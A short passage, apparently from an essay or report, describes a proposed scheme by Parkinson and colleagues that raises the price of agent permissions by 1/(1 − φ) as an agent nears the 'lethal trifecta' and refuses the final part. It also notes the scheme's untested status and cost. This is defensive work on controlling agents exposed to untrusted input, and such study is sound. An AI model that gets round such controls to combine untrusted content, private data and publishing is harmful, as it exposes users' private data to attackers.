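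Parkinson and colleagues raise the price of a permission as the agent gets closer to a dangerous combination, such as the three parts of the lethal trifecta. They multiply the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination the agent has already had during the session. The multiplier is 1.5 after one part of three and 3 after two, and the system always refuses the third part. Giving up a permission doesn't lower the multiplier, because the agent may still remember what it read.

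This design has not yet been tested, and it can't remove the underlying conflict. An agent that has read a stranger's bug report and a private file could not publish a fix in the same session, even if the user had asked it to.
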